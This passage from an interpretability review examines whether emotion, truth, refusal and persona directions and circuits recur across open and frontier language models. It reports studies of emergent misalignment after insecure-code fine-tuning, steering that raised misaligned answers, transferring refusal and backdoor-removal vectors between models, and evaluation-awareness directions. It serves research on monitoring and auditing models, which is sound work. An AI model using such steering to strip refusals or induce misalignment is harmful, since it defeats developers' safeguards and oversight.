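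Finer structure seems to recur about as well as the method allows. Hollowell used a clustering algorithm that starts from a random point to sort Gemma-2-27B's vectors into ten families, such as anger and fear. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, these families agreed with those published for Claude at 0.660 on average over 50 runs. The runs agreed with one another at 0.686, so Gemma's families differed from Claude's only slightly more than they differed from one run to the next.

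### How much the layers add

Before any layer processes the text, a language model looks up a fixed list of numbers for each token, called its *embedding*. Hollowell averaged these embeddings over the same stories and repeated the whole analysis. The first axis already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, compared with 0.72 at layer 31. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. Only arousal was largely missing, with a correlation of 0.18.

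Much of the agreement between models could therefore come from the stories. Stories about fear contain different words from stories about joy, even when they never name the emotion, and any model with reasonable embeddings will reflect that difference. Hollowell cites work from well before current language models that found valence among the leading axes of simple word embeddings. An untested frontier model is therefore very likely to have a valence axis too, but the finding is less informative because an axis that exists before the first layer runs reveals little about what the model computes.

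Two models with the same vectors may also differ in when those vectors are active. Anthropic found that Claude's vectors came from its first stage of training, on ordinary text, but that assistant training changed how active they were. Vectors such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" became more active, and intense ones such as "enthusiastic" became less active. Normal levels may therefore differ between assistants, so a monitor would have to be calibrated on the model it will be used on.

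A monitor should not rely on single tokens either. Hollowell ran the Gemma vectors over 47,274 documents and found the token where each vector was most active. For 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), this token was a number, punctuation mark, space or function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens more often (66%), so the emotion vectors do contain a signal, and the passages around their peaks usually had fitting emotional content. But closely related vectors were hard to tell apart. The 320 top results for sixteen vectors representing kinds of fear included only 72 different peaks. On this evidence, one could use the vectors to flag passages that express fear, but not to distinguish nervousness from terror.

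### Steering reversed in Llama

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the first part of the Claude study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then steered the model, which neither of the previous groups did. As probes, the emotion vectors worked much as they had in Claude. In 9 of 12 scenarios that implied an emotion without naming it, the vector for that emotion scored highest among the 12 tested. The "content" vector correlated with Llama's preferences at 0.70 and the "hostile" vector at −0.71, very close to Claude's figures for "blissful" and "hostile".

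Steering, however, mostly had the opposite effect to what it had in Claude. Positive emotions tended to lower the scores of the steered activities, and negative ones tended to raise them. Only 3 of 35 vectors had an effect in the expected direction, and the correlation was −0.962, compared with 0.85 in Claude. Hong takes the size of this correlation as confirmation of a strong causal structure and counts it as a success, since the criterion ignored the sign. But the sign matters most to someone who wants to use a finding from one model to control another.

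The correlation is also less impressive than it looks. Hong steered with the 35 emotions most strongly correlated with preferences, positively or negatively. These form two widely separated groups, so a difference between the groups is nearly enough to produce a high correlation.

The effects were also tiny. "Content" changed the average score by −4.6 points and "hostile" by +0.7, whereas the effects in Claude were in the hundreds. Hong attributes this to Llama's narrower range of scores, but the difference in range is too small to explain effects at least 45 times smaller. Hong's figures for the ranges, 690 points for Llama and about 2,500 for Claude, aren't comparable, because the first is the gap between averages for whole categories of activity and the second covers individual activities. Llama's scores for individual activities run from about 400 to 1,600, which is roughly half of Claude's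 range. Hong reports no comparison with random vectors of the same size, so it isn't clear that these small shifts have anything to do with emotion.

According to Hong, the sign reversed because positive emotions make Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls. A smaller run on the same model gives this some support. It used four categories of activity instead of eight, and all ten vectors tested had the expected effect. The vectors from the two runs were nearly the same (cosine similarity 0.95), so the list of activities may well have caused the reversal. But the Claude study used all eight categories and found no reversal. It also steered at several middle layers, whereas Hong steered at one, so the model was not the only difference between the experiments.

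Hong chose Llama 3.1 8B after screening several open models because it was the only one that steering had moved in both directions as expected. If the effect reverses even in this favourable case when the test changes, it may not have the same sign in a new model. None of the three replications tested whether emotion vectors affect blackmail or cheating.

### Sentiment, truth and refusal

The causal evidence is somewhat better for sentiment, which is closely related to valence. Hollowell cites two studies. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found that a recurrent network trained only to predict the next byte of text had a single neuron that represented sentiment and causally affected the output. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction with a causal role in transformers. Both studies are older than current assistants, but a feature that arises in two very different architectures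 is unlikely to depend on the details of either.

Researchers have found truth directions in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, which come from different developers. The causal role of these directions is less consistent. Steering worked to varying degrees in LLaMA-2, but the general direction that Ying and colleagues found in a later Llama model did not improve its answers. We can therefore expect a new model to have some direction that separates true from false statements of a given kind, but researchers will still have to find the right layer.

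Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction can mediate refusal, though other structures may also contribute.

It is harder to tell whether directions for evaluation awareness, the model's representation of being tested, carry over. Developers have studied them in their own models and described the tests in system cards, but testing one model doesn't show how often they recur in others. There is also less reason to expect them to recur in the same form. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that models represent emotions because this helps them predict human writing. An angry customer, for example, writes differently from a satisfied one. Knowing whether a text is part of an AI evaluation hardly helps to predict most human writing, so a direction for evaluation awareness probably depends more on later training, which differs between developers.

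### A persona subspace before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can appear to create a new direction when it only makes more use of an existing one. The best-studied case is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the implied intention behind the code evidently mattered more than the code itself.

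Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the structure responsible exists in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations over them had to come from the description. Nadaf summarised these differences in each of four subject areas, including code, as a *subspace* of four directions. The subspaces for different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 expected by chance.

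In the version fine-tuned on bad advice, 27.7% of answers were broadly misaligned. When Nadaf removed the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share fell to 0%, while removing a random subspace with as many dimensions left it at 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of the same size produced none. Few studies of behavioural directions include a specificity control for both removal and addition.

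The removal result has more than one possible explanation. The model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was being trained to give, so the intervention may have removed its ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to broad misalignment. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have carried much less of the activation, so removing it may have disturbed the model less. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by just 36%, so the rest may not depend on that subspace.

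All of this evidence comes from one model. Three versions of it, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, shifted in nearly the same direction, with a score of 0.90 against 0.11 for matched random changes. This shows that different kinds of bad advice have a similar effect on one model. Nadaf describes the versions as independently trained, but they all started from the same Qwen weights, so they count as a single observation when judging whether the effect recurs across models. It's also unclear where the subspace comes from, because Nadaf extracted it from a model that had already had assistant training, and it overlaps considerably with that model's direction for the assistant character.

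Evidence from other studies is mixed. Nadaf cites Drake and Eberstadt, who in 2026 removed a persona direction during fine-tuning at two other model sizes and also saw misalignment fall, but those were also Qwen2.5 models. In the same work, steering away from the direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, so a developer who knew the right direction could still increase misalignment by choosing the wrong intervention. Nadaf also cites Schreiber and Goldstein, who found that emergent misalignment largely fails to reproduce across open models. For now, the persona subspace is a good hypothesis to test outside Qwen, and a model might have it without being prone to emergent misalignment.

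### Shared information that may go unused

Usama and Chang offer evidence that models can share information without using it. They trained a probe on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then used the probe to predict a second model's success from its own activations. In this part of the study, which compared 14 models, the probes were right 66% of the time on average. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The probes beat this baseline for 78 of 91 pairs of models, but the average gain was only about three percentage points.

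Even this small gain may not come from a shared representation of correctness. Language models tend to fail on the same problems, and the study's 800 problems came from four benchmarks of unequal difficulty, so a probe that only detected which kinds of question are hard would beat the baseline. The models also have different numbers of activations per token, so a probe trained on one can't be applied to another without converting the activations, and the methods section doesn't describe a conversion.

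Usama and Chang tested whether the models use this information by removing the part of the activations that best predicted correctness. Only 1.5% of answers changed, but this test covered just the five problems that all 14 models had solved. If they ran it on every model, about one answer in 70 changed. They then repeated the test on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of answers changed on average across eight models.

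The paper concludes that the models encode correctness but barely use it. The results fit that conclusion, but they also fit the less surprising explanation that a model doesn't need to represent whether its answer will be right to produce it, just as students can solve a problem without estimating their chances. Most of the problems were also easy, so a small disturbance was unlikely to change the answer. The experiment gives no reason to think that shared features generally go unused.

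The other part of Usama and Chang's argument, the drop in overall similarity after the layer where correctness becomes predictable, is also weaker than it looks. The early layers' similarity score of 0.875 is hardly above the 0.864 for untrained models, so it does not support their view that findings about input processing should carry over. Support for that view has to come from work that matches particular features.

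Chance inflates this measure, so it can't explain the low score for later layers (0.274), and late layers probably do differ more in their overall geometry. But a particular direction can recur even where the overall geometry differs, and similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the same study, models scored as slightly more similar when they gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906).

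### The strongest claim for each kind

The table ranks the kinds of feature roughly by how well the evidence supports their presence in a model that no one has examined.

| Kind | Evidence across models | Causal role | Strongest claim about an untested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence of emotions | Claude, Apertus and two Gemma models; partly present in embeddings | Strong in Claude; very small and reversed in Llama | It very probably has a valence axis, but the layer and the effect of steering are unknown |
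| Sentiment | A recurrent network and transformers | Shown in both | It probably has a sentiment direction with some effect on its output |
| Truth | Llama, Gemma and Qwen | Shown in LLaMA-2; mixed in a later Llama | It probably has a direction that separates true from false statements of some kinds |
| Arousal of emotions | Depends on the stories, the emotions and the layer | No separate test | It may have an arousal axis |
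| Persona subspace | Qwen2.5 only | Shown, with random controls | A related Qwen model may have one; for other families it is a hypothesis |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | 14 models, about three points above the baseline | Removal changed 1.5–5.5% of answers | Its activations may contain some information about which problems are hard |

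## Which circuits carry over

Circuits can differ between models in more ways than features can, because they have several parts and connections. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, for example, a model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Two models may share the *task*, meaning that both give the right name. They may also share the *algorithm*, for instance ruling out the name that appears twice and copying the other. If they share the *components* too, the same kinds of attention heads carry out each step in both.

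Researchers often cite evidence for one kind of similarity as evidence for another. For example, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites the presence of induction heads, successor heads and duplication heads in several models as evidence for universal circuits. But these heads are components, and a circuit with several parts may recur less often than any one of them. The review also cites a finding that two different tasks rely on some of the same heads, which is evidence of similarity between tasks, not between models.

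### Induction heads

The circuit with the best evidence of recurring is *induction*, which continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt", induction predicts "Sally". In a transformer, two attention heads in different layers are enough:

1. At "Sally", a *previous-token head* attends to the token before it and adds to the activations the information that this token was "Aunt".
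2. At the second "Aunt", an *induction head* in a later layer looks for a token that came after "Aunt" and therefore attends to "Sally".
3. The induction head copies "Sally" to the current position, which makes it a more likely next token.

The search in step 2 is a multiplication. The head scores each earlier token by combining the activation at the current position, $h_q$, with the activation at the earlier one, $h_k$:

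$$\text{score} = h_q^\top W h_k$$

Here $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, and the head attends most to the tokens with the highest scores. In an induction head, the score is high when $h_q$ encodes "this token is Aunt" and $h_k$ encodes "the previous token was Aunt". Without the previous-token head, $h_k$ would lack this information, so the induction head could not find the match.

Olsson and colleagues described induction heads in 2022 and found them in transformers of many sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) confirmed this for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In most of these models, induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens of training, about when Trott saw previous-token heads appear.

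Mamba has no attention heads, but it can continue repeated sequences too. It carries information forward in a *state* that it updates at every token. Wang and colleagues traced the mechanism by replacing activations along one path at a time with activations from a run on a different text. Replacing the state just before the final token had the largest effect in layer 17 of 24, a weaker one in layer 20 and little in most other layers. In layer 17, a convolution that mixes each token with the three before it had combined "Aunt" and "Sally" and written the result into the state, so the model could retrieve "Sally" at the final token.

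Mamba's convolution therefore plays the same role as the previous-token head, but Mamba writes the combined information into its state one token late, at the token after "Sally". Wang and colleagues don't know why, although they saw the same delay in an early look at IOI. They conclude that both architectures implement the same algorithm, but acknowledge that their comparison is only qualitative.

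There is also evidence from a commercial model. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They used SAEs to split the attention score into a sum over pairs of latents:

$$h_q^\top W h_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i^\top W u_j) + \text{remainder}$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $a_i$ is its activity at the current position, and $b_j$ is the activity of latent $j$ at the earlier position. The largest terms show which pairs of latents made the head attend where it did.

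The researchers gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and found both steps of the mechanism. A small set of heads moved information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where latents for "the last token was Aunt" became active. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching the "name of an aunt or uncle" latents at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally".

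Haiku's matching therefore uses meaning as well as the literal token, and it involves far more than two heads. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to change the prediction, probably because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they held the attention of all other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. These results come from only a few prompts, but they suggest that the simple circuit describes what a larger model does well but doesn't reliably show which parts one would have to change to stop it.

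### One task in several models

Tigges and colleagues also examined whole circuits for IOI and three other simple tasks. At many points in training, they searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. The heads in a circuit sometimes changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. All of these models come from the Pythia suite, so the study provides little evidence about models from other developers.

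A component that appears in two models may affect performance differently in each. *Copy suppression heads* make a model less likely to repeat a word it already strongly predicts. In the original IOI circuit, found in GPT-2 small, these heads hurt performance by suppressing the correct name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong name.

Differences were larger across model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers, while OLMoE 1B-7B is a *mixture of experts*, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLP blocks. Each model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the wrong one on at least 99.6% of 500 IOI prompts.

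Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns and replaced each group's output with its average. Besides previous-token and induction heads, the groups included *name-mover heads*, which attend to the correct name, and *S-inhibition heads*, which attend to the repeated name. The table shows how much each replacement changed the share of prompts where the correct name was the model's top prediction, in percentage points.

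| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head is different in each model. Across four tasks, Xu found no two combinations of task and model in which the same type was most important and had a similar effect size. But comparing only the most important types misses some agreement. Removing S-inhibition heads had almost the same effect in Pythia and OLMo, much larger than the average effect of removing random heads from the same layers (−4 and −7 points). In OLMoE, removing them barely changed the top prediction but cut the average gap between the scores of the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads may therefore have some role in all three models.

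The result for Pythia's name-mover heads also conflicts with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that such heads were among the main contributors to IOI in Pythia. This may be because other heads compensate when the name-mover heads are removed. In Xu's experiment, removing the name-mover heads alone raised accuracy by 7 points and removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33, but removing both lowered it by 53 and made the model prefer the wrong name on average. A model that performs well without a component may still use it when it is present.

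There are two reasons to be cautious about Xu's exact numbers. Xu reports that GPT-2 small prefers the correct name on only 57% of prompts, even though researchers first found the IOI circuit in that model. In the Pythia suite, Tigges and colleagues found that all but the smallest model learned the task about equally well. Xu's prompts or scoring may therefore differ from those in the other studies in a way that affects the results. Xu also studied only one trained copy of each model, so some of the differences between models could come from the random seed instead of the architecture or training data.

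The contrast was even sharper for numerical comparison. The models had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing the five heads whose attention best fitted this task lowered Pythia's score by 69 percentage points, but OLMo's by only 1 and OLMoE's by 5. Removing random heads had almost no effect in any of the three. Anyone who assumed from the Pythia result that the other two models also depend on such heads would have been badly wrong.

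### Retraining and changing the architecture

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how much attention heads vary when only the random seed changes. They trained 26 small transformer designs, with 50 copies of each design that had up to eight layers and five copies of each 12-layer design. They compared each head's attention pattern with those of all heads in the same layer of another copy and took the highest cosine similarity. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities over the other copies.

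In an eight-layer design, the average stability of heads was close to 1 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5 and rose again in the last layers. In deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more to the model's output than stable heads in the same layer. Adding weight decay, a training method that keeps weights small, made heads considerably more stable. This complicates reasoning about a closed model, because a training choice that may hardly affect its performance can affect which heads recur.

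Attention patterns always overlap to some extent, because the first token can only attend to itself, so a stability of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of heads recur. If one head always attends to the current token and another always attends to the previous one, they agree only on the first token. Their cosine similarity on a prompt of $n$ tokens is therefore $1/n$, which is 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls as prompts get longer, and this shrinking overlap may explain part of the decline. Like Trott's, their measure covers only attention patterns, not causal roles.

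Architecture can affect how spread out a circuit is. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5, which uses *grouped-query attention*, where several heads share part of their computation. Circuits for IOI, induction and factual recall were more concentrated and more stable in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia models of similar size. The two families also differ in training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of attention design. Within Qwen2.5, the factual recall circuit changed abruptly above a certain model size, so extrapolating from small models is risky even within a family.

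### A matched comparison in vision models

Most of these studies find a circuit in each model separately and then compare them. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues instead trained a shared set of features across all layers of two vision models and used it to find each model's circuits for classes such as "rabbit". Typically, a few hundred features appeared in both models' circuits. In both models, these features alone gave 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy. Hundreds of other shared features were in only one model's circuit, so a feature can be present in both models but matter for the task in only one.

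The researchers also transferred a class from one model to the other without training the receiving model further, which is stronger evidence than a similarity score. But some of the overlap may come from training, as with the dictionary that Ognev and colleagues trained on four language models. The two models are also image classifiers, and the rate may be quite different for circuits in language models.

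### Why equal behaviour does not mean an equal circuit

If two models give the same answers, it's tempting to assume that they compute them in the same way. Modular addition shows why this may be wrong. It works like a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. A network could place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. For 3 and 5, the angles are 90 and 150 degrees, and their sum, 240 degrees, points to 8. Alternatively, it could find the midpoint between the two numbers and double the angle of that point. For angles $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the midpoint is

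$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right)$$

For 3 and 5, the midpoint lies at 120 degrees, and doubling this gives 8, the same answer as adding the angles. The methods differ for 3 and 9, where adding the angles correctly gives 12 but the midpoint is the centre of the dial and has no angle. A test without pairs of numbers opposite each other on the dial would not reveal which method a network used.

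*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which two models with different initialisations developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained to compose permutations differed less. They used the same algorithm, but with different matrices.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested the problem on a much larger scale. They trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is balanced. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a sequence of length $n$. Two rules fit the training data:

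- Counting: the totals are equal, so $o(n) = c(n)$.
- Nesting: the totals are equal and no bracket closes before it opens, so $o(j) \ge c(j)$ for every $j$ as well.

The sequence "(())" satisfies both rules, while "))((" satisfies only the counting rule. The training data contained no sequences like the second, so a model could learn either rule and be right every time. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

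The models split into three groups on sequences like "))((". Some accepted nearly all of them, as the counting rule implies, while others mostly rejected them. A small third group accepted a sequence if it began with an opening bracket. These models could not have relied on this shortcut for familiar inputs, because it misclassifies half of the unbalanced training sequences. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar data.

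Even models that followed the same rule could differ internally. Li and colleagues found attention heads that track where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule. When they made all heads attend equally to every earlier token, models with one type of tracking head got worse at applying the rule, but models with another type got better. Heads of the second type worked against the rule, even though models that had them usually followed it.

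Testing interventions only on familiar inputs would have missed most of this. The same change to the attention heads lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by just 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new sequences were weakly correlated (0.24). Even if an intervention has the same effect in an open model and a closed one on ordinary prompts, their circuits may respond differently to the unusual prompts that auditors often care about.

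The split also occurred in 79 small models trained to turn English statements into questions. A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules move "does" in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", but in "My unicorn that does wait can move", the first rule wrongly moves "does" instead of "can". Again, all the models were perfect on the training distribution, but some had learned the first rule and others the second.

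Li and colleagues deliberately made their training data ambiguous. A frontier model's data are far more varied and probably include many examples that rule out simple shortcuts, so large models may disagree with one another less often. But no dataset covers every input, and Li and colleagues expect larger scale to reduce random variation without eliminating it.

### What predicts whether a circuit recurs

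Trott suggests that mechanisms recur more often if they work directly on tokens and help predict the next one. Induction fits this well, because repeated names and phrases are common in text and nearly every language model benefits from copying them. Many models are likely to learn a task that helps with their training objective, but they won't necessarily learn the same algorithm for it. In the modular addition and bracket experiments, the task was the whole training objective, and networks still learned different solutions.

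The number of available algorithms probably matters more. Li and colleagues' study comes closest to testing this directly, because it varied the number of layers. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and all those trained with weight decay learned to count. Models with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the random seed and the training settings. For most natural language tasks, however, nobody knows how many algorithms are available, so this predictor is hard to use in advance.

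The evidence that simple operations on tokens carry over is weaker. The stable first layers in Bali and colleagues' models fit this idea, but the last layers were fairly stable too. Xu cites work that found successor heads, which continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and several other models. But in all three models Xu tested, the effect of removing heads selected for a similar task was not clearly larger than the effect of removing random heads. Counting brackets is also a simple operation, and models trained on the same brackets still differed.

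None of these studies used the predictors to rank circuits in advance and then measured how often each circuit recurred. For now, we can be fairly confident that an unexamined transformer has some form of induction, but we can't be confident about which heads carry it out. We have less reason to expect models to share a circuit for deception, since they could deceive in many different ways.

### Comparisons with frontier models

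No study described here matched a circuit component by component between an open language model and a frontier one. The closest evidence comes from *attribution graphs*, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Researchers first used them on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, report that later work on small open models reproduced many of the original findings. For example, when Gemma-2-2B completes "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas activate first, then features that promote "Austin". The model also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

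This is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how often circuits recur across models. An attribution graph shows how a model handled one prompt, not its general algorithm, and two models could produce similar graphs for one question about Dallas but store facts differently. The behaviours researchers have studied in small models are also often simpler than those in Haiku.

The choice of tool can affect the findings as much as the choice of model. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some research describes addition in transformers as trigonometry on a helix-shaped representation of numbers, while attribution graphs of the same task show something closer to a lookup table. Two analyses of the same model, GPT-2, also differ somewhat on how it compares years. A comparison between Llama and a commercial assistant would therefore need to use the same tool, interventions and large set of prompts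 for both models.

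## Transferring a direction with a map fitted between models

In most of the studies so far, researchers searched each model separately and then compared the results. They can also use a map between the two models' activations to calculate where a direction from the source should lie in the target. If the calculated direction works in the target, that is more direct evidence than a similarity score. Two papers from 2026 tested this and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

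### Fitting the map

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same prompts and record one activation per prompt from a chosen layer, usually over the last token. They subtract each model's average and stack the source's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the target's as the rows of $Y$. *Ridge regression* then finds the matrix $W$ that brings $XW$ close to $Y$ while keeping the entries of $W$ small:

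$$W = \arg\min_W \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large entries in the map. Without this penalty, a small set of prompts would not determine the map. For instance, Qwen2.5-1.5B represents each token with 1,536 numbers, so with fewer prompts than that, many different maps would fit the data perfectly.

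A direction $\delta_S$ in the source, written as a row of numbers, becomes $\delta_S W$ in the target. The prompts need no labels. Researchers use labels only to find $\delta_S$ in the source.

A probe needs a different calculation, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain. A steering direction is something to add to the target's activation, so it goes forward through $W$. A probe $w$ instead turns an activation into a score. To score a target activation $h_T$ with the source's probe, one first converts the activation back with a map $V$, fitted from target to source:

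$$(h_T V)\,w = h_T\,(V w)$$

The carried probe is therefore $Vw$. If the probe is a difference of means, researchers can also carry it forward like a steering direction.

Several papers from 2025 had already transferred steering vectors between models. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) used vectors from a small model to steer a larger one. But without a specificity control, a large effect doesn't show that the map transferred the right direction.

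### A misalignment direction that failed its controls

In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used. Across 115 prompts, the number of answers containing code that wasn't called for rose from 4 to between 43 and 76, depending on the model. This is a crude measure of misalignment, since an answer can contain unwanted code without being harmful.

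The misalignment direction was the fine-tuned model's average activation at the last layer minus the original model's. Subtracting a model's own direction reduced the number of affected answers by 21 to 51. Syed compared this with subtracting three controls of equal length: a random direction, a direction at right angles to the real one, and the direction from a wrong layer. The real direction passed if each control reduced the number of affected answers by less than half as much. It passed in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, but in Gemma the result depended on which random vector Syed drew.

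Syed then transferred the directions between all 12 ordered pairs of models. The mapped direction reduced the number of affected answers by 13 to 46 in six pairs, and by at most one in the other six. But in all six successful pairs, a random direction achieved at least half of the reduction, and in five of them the orthogonal direction did too. Syed concludes that directions found within a model have a specific effect on the behaviour, while mapped directions suppress it only as a general disturbance would. The paper reports only whether each control passed or failed, so some mapped directions may still have worked better than random ones.

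Another of Syed's checks looks less reliable. Syed fine-tuned Qwen on secure code, found an effect size of 0.0, and took this as evidence that the direction reflects the insecure content rather than fine-tuning in general. But fine-tuning on any data normally shifts a model's activations at least slightly, so an effect size of 0.0 could mean that the weights from the secure-code training were not active during the test.

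### Three tools across 110 pairs

Five months later, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, reported far better results. They used 11 assistant models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which gave 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools, each based on differences between average activations:

- A correctness direction, which picks the answer to a multiple-choice question. They built it from 50 questions with known answers and tested it on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong.
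- A sentiment probe, which they built from 100 film reviews.
- A refusal direction, which they scored by how often adding it made a model decline harmless requests.

They measured success as *recovery*, the share of the effect of the target's own tool that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{\text{carried}} - E_0}{E_{\text{native}} - E_0}$$

$E_0$ is the result without any tool. For example, Llama-3.1-8B picks the right TruthfulQA answer 34% of the time unaided and 78% of the time with its own correctness direction. A transferred direction that reached 67% would have a recovery of 33/44, or 75%.

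The researchers varied only the prompts used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. Another version added unlabelled *task prompts*, which resemble the text the tool reads. For the correctness task, these were 200 questions per dataset, each paired with all of its candidate answers, without marking which was right.

| Map or control | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy | Induced refusal |
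|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic questions only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% | 2% |
| General questions | 16% | 77% | 81.7% | 54% |
| General, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% | 88% |
| General, plus task prompts | 88% | 98% | 89.6% | 102% |
| Random source direction through the general map | −149% | −3% | 47.5% | 0% |

All columns except sentiment accuracy show recovery. The carried sentiment probes matched the targets' own, which averaged 89.5%. Recovery on ARC can fall far below zero because using a random direction gives roughly chance accuracy, which is lower than the model's unaided accuracy.

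The last row is a control that Syed did not run, and it tests whether anything passed through the map would have an effect. Random directions chosen in the target model itself did no better, recovering about 1% of induced refusal.

The general map did poorly on ARC even though the data used to fit it included 600 ARC questions. That data contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. A map can therefore fail on a topic its data covered if the data lacked the kind of text the direction is applied to.

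The high recovery rates are weak evidence of how often a target has the feature, because Armstrong and colleagues included only targets whose own direction worked. On ARC, they left out Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose own correctness directions barely helped or made them worse, and for refusal they left out Mistral-7B. They also used the target's own refusal direction to choose the layer and strength of steering. In Qwen2.5-72B, that direction had no effect at a quarter or half of the model's depth, but full effect at three quarters. Someone with only a carried direction who tried it at half depth would have wrongly concluded that it didn't transfer.

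The refusal result is also weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than Armstrong and colleagues suggest. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts form two separate clusters in both models. A map fitted on these prompts will then carry the direction between the source's clusters to the direction between the target's clusters, even if the models use the distinction differently. In that case, the result shows that both models represent the two kinds of prompt differently, and that this difference affects refusal in the target.

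The correctness results are harder to explain in this way. The axis along which the target's activations varied most over the same ARC answers was no use for picking the right one (a recovery of −14%), so the map had to transfer a less obvious distinction.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these differences by how much of the direction the map's data cover. They define the *coverage score* as

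$$c = \frac{\lVert \delta_S S \rVert}{\lVert \delta_S \rVert}, \qquad S = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top X$$

Multiplying by $S$ keeps the parts of the direction along which the source model's activations varied a lot in the data used to fit the map, and shrinks the rest towards zero. The score is therefore 1 if the data cover the whole direction and 0 if the activations never vary along it.

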